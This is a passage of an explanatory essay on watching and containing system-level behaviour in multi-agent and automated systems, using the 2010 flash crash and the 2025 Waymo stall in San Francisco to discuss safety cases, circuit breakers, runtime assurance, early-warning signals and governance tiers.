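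The risk analysis framework by Reid and colleagues describes three tiers of governance, which help to show who could write a safety case for a whole system. If one organisation governs every agent, it can test the whole group and take responsibility for the argument. When several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, none of them controls the whole, so the rules would have to require them to share evidence and report changes. The open internet has no central authority, so nobody is in a position to argue that the entire population is safe. A company could still argue that its own agent stays within certain limits whatever the others do.

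For a group under one organisation, we can turn the contract that limited the error cascade into part of a safety case. The main claim might be that one agent's error will on average affect no more than five agents, including the first. The argument would have two supporting claims:

- No agent can exchange messages with more than 20 others. The evidence would be a proof about the program that delivers the messages.
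- An agent picks up an error from an affected contact with a probability of at most 4 per cent, whatever it has heard before. The evidence would be tests of single agents with many different message histories.

These two claims imply the main one, as they did in the contract. Running the whole group with planted errors would provide a separate check. The case would apply to a group of any size, but only with the language model, instructions and tools used in the tests. It would also have to require new tests after any update to the model, because a rise in the probability from 4 to 5 per cent would remove the bound.

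This argument covers only one hazard. The hospital's two agents could satisfy both claims and still publish patients' records by combining their abilities, so the full case would need another argument about what the agents can do together.

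## How is system-level behaviour watched and contained in operation?

A safety case becomes outdated unless somebody watches the system and can step in when its behaviour changes. Watching each component separately is not enough. In both the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and the stalling of Waymo's driverless cars during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, most components did what their designers intended, and some of the harm came from the components' own safety measures.

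### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

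Volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. When traders quickly pass the same contracts back and forth, every resale counts as volume, so a program like this one sells faster even though no new buyers have appeared. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. If it kept to its target, about 390,000 contracts changed hands in that time, yet the traders who buy to resell within the day never held more than 6,000 between them. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

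Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini transactions from the day of the crash and the three days before. The high-frequency traders, who trade the most, adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days, but the slower market makers did not. A test of one high-frequency program on an ordinary day would therefore have found nothing unusual. Even CME, the company that runs the E-mini market, could argue that its market had worked. Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate included a section headed "The CME Markets Functioned Properly on May 6, 2010".

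The trouble then spread to individual shares. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* gives the regulators' explanation that automated systems at the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had paused, as designed, when prices moved beyond certain limits. Staff had to judge whether it was safe to restart. Some firms offered much worse prices, some withdrew completely, and some traded by hand but could not keep up. Pausing protects a firm from trading in conditions it doesn't understand, but when many firms pause together, sellers have almost nobody to sell to. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

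### The stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", which created a backlog and left some cars waiting at junctions.

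According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

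By Waymo's account, simultaneous requests for help caused at least part of the stall. It is unclear how much, because Waymo says some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and has not published a breakdown. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo's representatives also declined to tell a city hearing how many remote operators the company has per car. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), thought the cars' software had not failed and called the problem an "operational management failure".

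A simple model with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose that during a power cut each moving car asks for help once every ten minutes on average, and that the operators can answer 40 requests per minute. A fleet of 300 cars makes 30 requests per minute and gets prompt answers. A fleet of 800 would make 80 if all its cars were moving, so a queue builds up until only 400 are moving and requests fall to the 40 per minute that the operators can answer. The other 400 stand still, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer. Above 400 cars, every car added to the fleet only lengthens the queue, although each one behaves as it would in a fleet of 300. Waymo introduced its confirmation rule during early deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts.

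*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also says that a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, so a second shared resource was overloaded.

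### Halting a market

A circuit breaker stops trading when a price moves too far. It acts on a macro variable, since a market price depends on all the traders' orders. It works without anyone having to diagnose why the price is moving.

The E-mini market already had an automatic trading pause in 2010, called Stop Logic. It was designed for stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. Each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If a chain of these orders would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a per cent at the time, the exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

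Stop Logic paused futures trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 on 6 May. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. This suggests that the pause gave buyers time to return, although prices had fallen so far that they might have returned anyway. The pause covered only the futures. Shares kept trading, and some of their worst prices came after the pause.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, then agreed a trial rule with the exchanges. Under the rule, trading in any S&P 500 share that rose or fell by 10 per cent within five minutes would stop for five minutes (Gordon, 2010, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*). About 30 of these shares had fallen that far on 6 May. But the absurd prices had affected more than 300 securities. Many of them were exchange-traded funds, baskets of shares that trade like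 a single share, which this version of the rule did not cover.

Price bands block orders or trades too far from a recent reference price but let trading continue inside the band. With a reference price of $40, a 10 per cent band would block any trade below $36, including a sudden sale at $16. A slower fall can stay within the band because the reference price moves with the market. Ten successive falls of 5 per cent, for example, would take the price from $40 to about $24 without leaving the band.

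A halt might also hasten the fall it is meant to stop. Suppose a share has lost 8 per cent and will stop trading at 10. An owner who would otherwise have waited may sell at once to avoid getting stuck, and buyers may hold back until after the halt. But owners may be less likely to panic if they know that trading will stop before the price collapses. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) used NASDAQ order data to study the pauses introduced after May 2010. They found that the existence of the rule alone changed how traders behaved, and they describe it as a safeguard. An engineer therefore cannot work out the effect of a circuit breaker by adding halts to old trading data and replaying them, because the traders in those data did not expect a halt. The case for a pause is strongest when prices fall because buyers cannot react in time, as in 2010, since a pause only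 postpones a fall caused by bad news.

The same idea could apply to LLM agents. In the group of fifty agents where one error could spread to forty, a monitor could hold all messages once five had repeated the same unverified claim. The monitor would have to recognise the claim in different wordings, which is harder than reading a price.

### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance puts the safeguard inside each component. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network too complex to verify, normally runs the component. A monitor checks the component's state many times a second and hands control to a much simpler controller when the component nears a safety limit. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. The method is attractive for components that keep learning because the guarantee doesn't depend on what the advanced controller has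 learned.

The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still keep the component within the limit. Take a cloakroom robot that must stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest. Suppose it is travelling at 1 metre per second, its top speed, and can slow down by 0.5 metres per second every second. Slowing to 0.25 takes 1.5 seconds, during which the robot covers 0.94 metres. A guest walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 2.25. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the two can also get 0.25 metres closer before the next check. The robot must therefore switch whenever a guest is within

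3 + 0.94 + 2.25 + 0.25 ≈ 6.4 metres.

In a crowded cloakroom, nearly every robot would be this close to a guest most of the time, so the guarantee would make the swarm very slow. A lower top speed would reduce the switching distance. The monitor should also wait until the guest is further away, say seven metres, before switching back, or control could switch rapidly between the two controllers.

Each robot can keep this guarantee while the swarm becomes dangerous, as when robots that stop for safety block the fire exit. The market-makers' pauses and the Waymo cars' waiting had the same weakness. Stopping is safe for one component only if the others leave enough room on the road, or if enough buyers remain in the market.

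Engineers can also underestimate how many components will stop at once. If each of 800 cars is in its safe mode 1 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, about eight are stopped at any moment, and hardly ever more than twenty. But a power cut affects every car in the area at once, so the stops are no longer independent and the estimate is too low when the operator most needs it.

One remedy is a better fallback, such as moving clear of the junction or exit before stopping. Another is a second monitor that counts how many components are in their safe mode and acts on the total. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. In the model above, if this cut requests to one per car every 30 minutes, 800 cars would make about 27 per minute and the queue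 would disappear.

The fallback for the whole fleet needs testing too. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had been suspended.

### Slower recovery as a warning

An operator would prefer to act before a system reaches its threshold. Some systems give a warning, because they recover more slowly from small disturbances as the threshold approaches. In the car model, let N be the number of cars and q the number waiting. The queue changes each minute by about

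(N − q)/10 − 40,

which is the number of new requests minus the number answered. Suppose that 40 cars are waiting after a brief surge. The queue clears in about 3 minutes if N is 300, 11 minutes if it is 380 and 22 minutes if it is 395. At 400 it never quite clears. An operator who timed these recoveries as the fleet grew could see the limit coming while the average wait was still short.

Slow recovery also increases the variance of the macro variable, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Let x be the variable's distance from its normal value. In the simplest model,

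xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ,

where φ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step and ε is random noise with variance σ². The variance of x is then σ²/(1 − φ²), and both it and the recovery time grow without limit as φ approaches 1:

| φ | Steps for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3σ² |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3σ² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50σ² |

The crash of 2010 offers a partial test. The same shares and funds trade on several exchanges, and traders known as arbitrageurs normally remove any price gap by buying where the price is low and selling where it is high. This connects a large seller in one market to buyers in the others. Menkveld (2017) argues that unusually large gaps indicate that this connection has weakened and that a price jump has become more likely. A persistent gap resembles the slowing in the model because the market is slow to remove a disturbance.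 INSEAD Knowledge, in an article on the same research, reports that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. The underlying paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes its evidence as suggestive. Kirilenko and colleagues mention another study that found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the crash.

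Both signals come from research on a day already known to have ended in a crash. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers would also have to count the days when the same signal appeared and no crash followed.

Some false alarms are unavoidable because φ is estimated from noisy data. If φ is steady at 0.5, an estimate from 50 observations has a standard error of about √((1 − 0.5²)/50) = 0.12. An alarm set at 0.7 will then go off in about one stable period in twenty. If φ has risen to 0.8, the same alarm will miss it about one time in eight. If one period in a thousand comes before a real transition, there will be about 50 false alarms for each such period, so only about 2 per cent of alarms will be genuine. An operator could reasonably respond to an alarm by looking more closely or adding staff, but not by shutting the system down every time.

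A large shock can also push a system past its threshold before its recovery from small disturbances has slowed. If 800 cars each normally ask for help once an hour, they make about 13 requests per minute, a third of what our operators can handle, and small queues clear quickly. A power cut that raises the rate to one request per car every ten minutes immediately takes the fleet to twice the operators' limit. There would have been no sign of this in the previous week's records. In San Francisco the better warning was outside the fleet, since Waymo's cars were detecting dark traffic signals five hours before the requests surged. There had also been a near miss on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, emergency dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

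### Who is able to act

All these remedies need someone who can observe the whole system and has the authority to intervene. Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report for the Australian government describes three tiers of governance, and who can fill this role differs between them. An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, not on how capable they are.

Under singular governance, the one organisation in charge can monitor the whole group, change every agent's rules and stop them all. Waymo has this control over its cars, but almost an hour still passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Reid and colleagues note that agents can act faster than people can intervene and that human oversight becomes overloaded, so they recommend relying more on automatic limits. Waymo also controlled only the cars, and the dispatchers who needed a road cleared had to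 wait on the telephone.

Under federated governance, organisations can act together through the body that administers their common rules. The US stock exchanges could agree to halt a share because they had a common regulator. Duffy's testimony called for consistent circuit-breaker rules across markets because a pause on one exchange does not stop trading on the others. San Francisco expects more driverless-car companies, and each might have a tolerable number of stopped cars while the total blocks the streets. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo has released some totals but treats the detailed records as confidential. The city needs such records from every company to calculate the macro variable that matters most to it, the total number of stopped cars across all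 fleets.

In open environments, where nobody is in charge, each agent has to treat the others as untrusted unless it can verify them. Reid and colleagues expect any common protection to come from voluntary standards and public infrastructure, such as registries of agents' identities and shared logs. These could help people detect a cascade, but would not give anyone the power to halt it. An organisation can still restrict what its own agents do, withdraw them when conditions look abnormal, or keep them out of such environments altogether. Withdrawing agents is risky if others have come to depend on them. The trading firms that withdrew to protect themselves on 6 May 2010 left some shares with almost no buyers.
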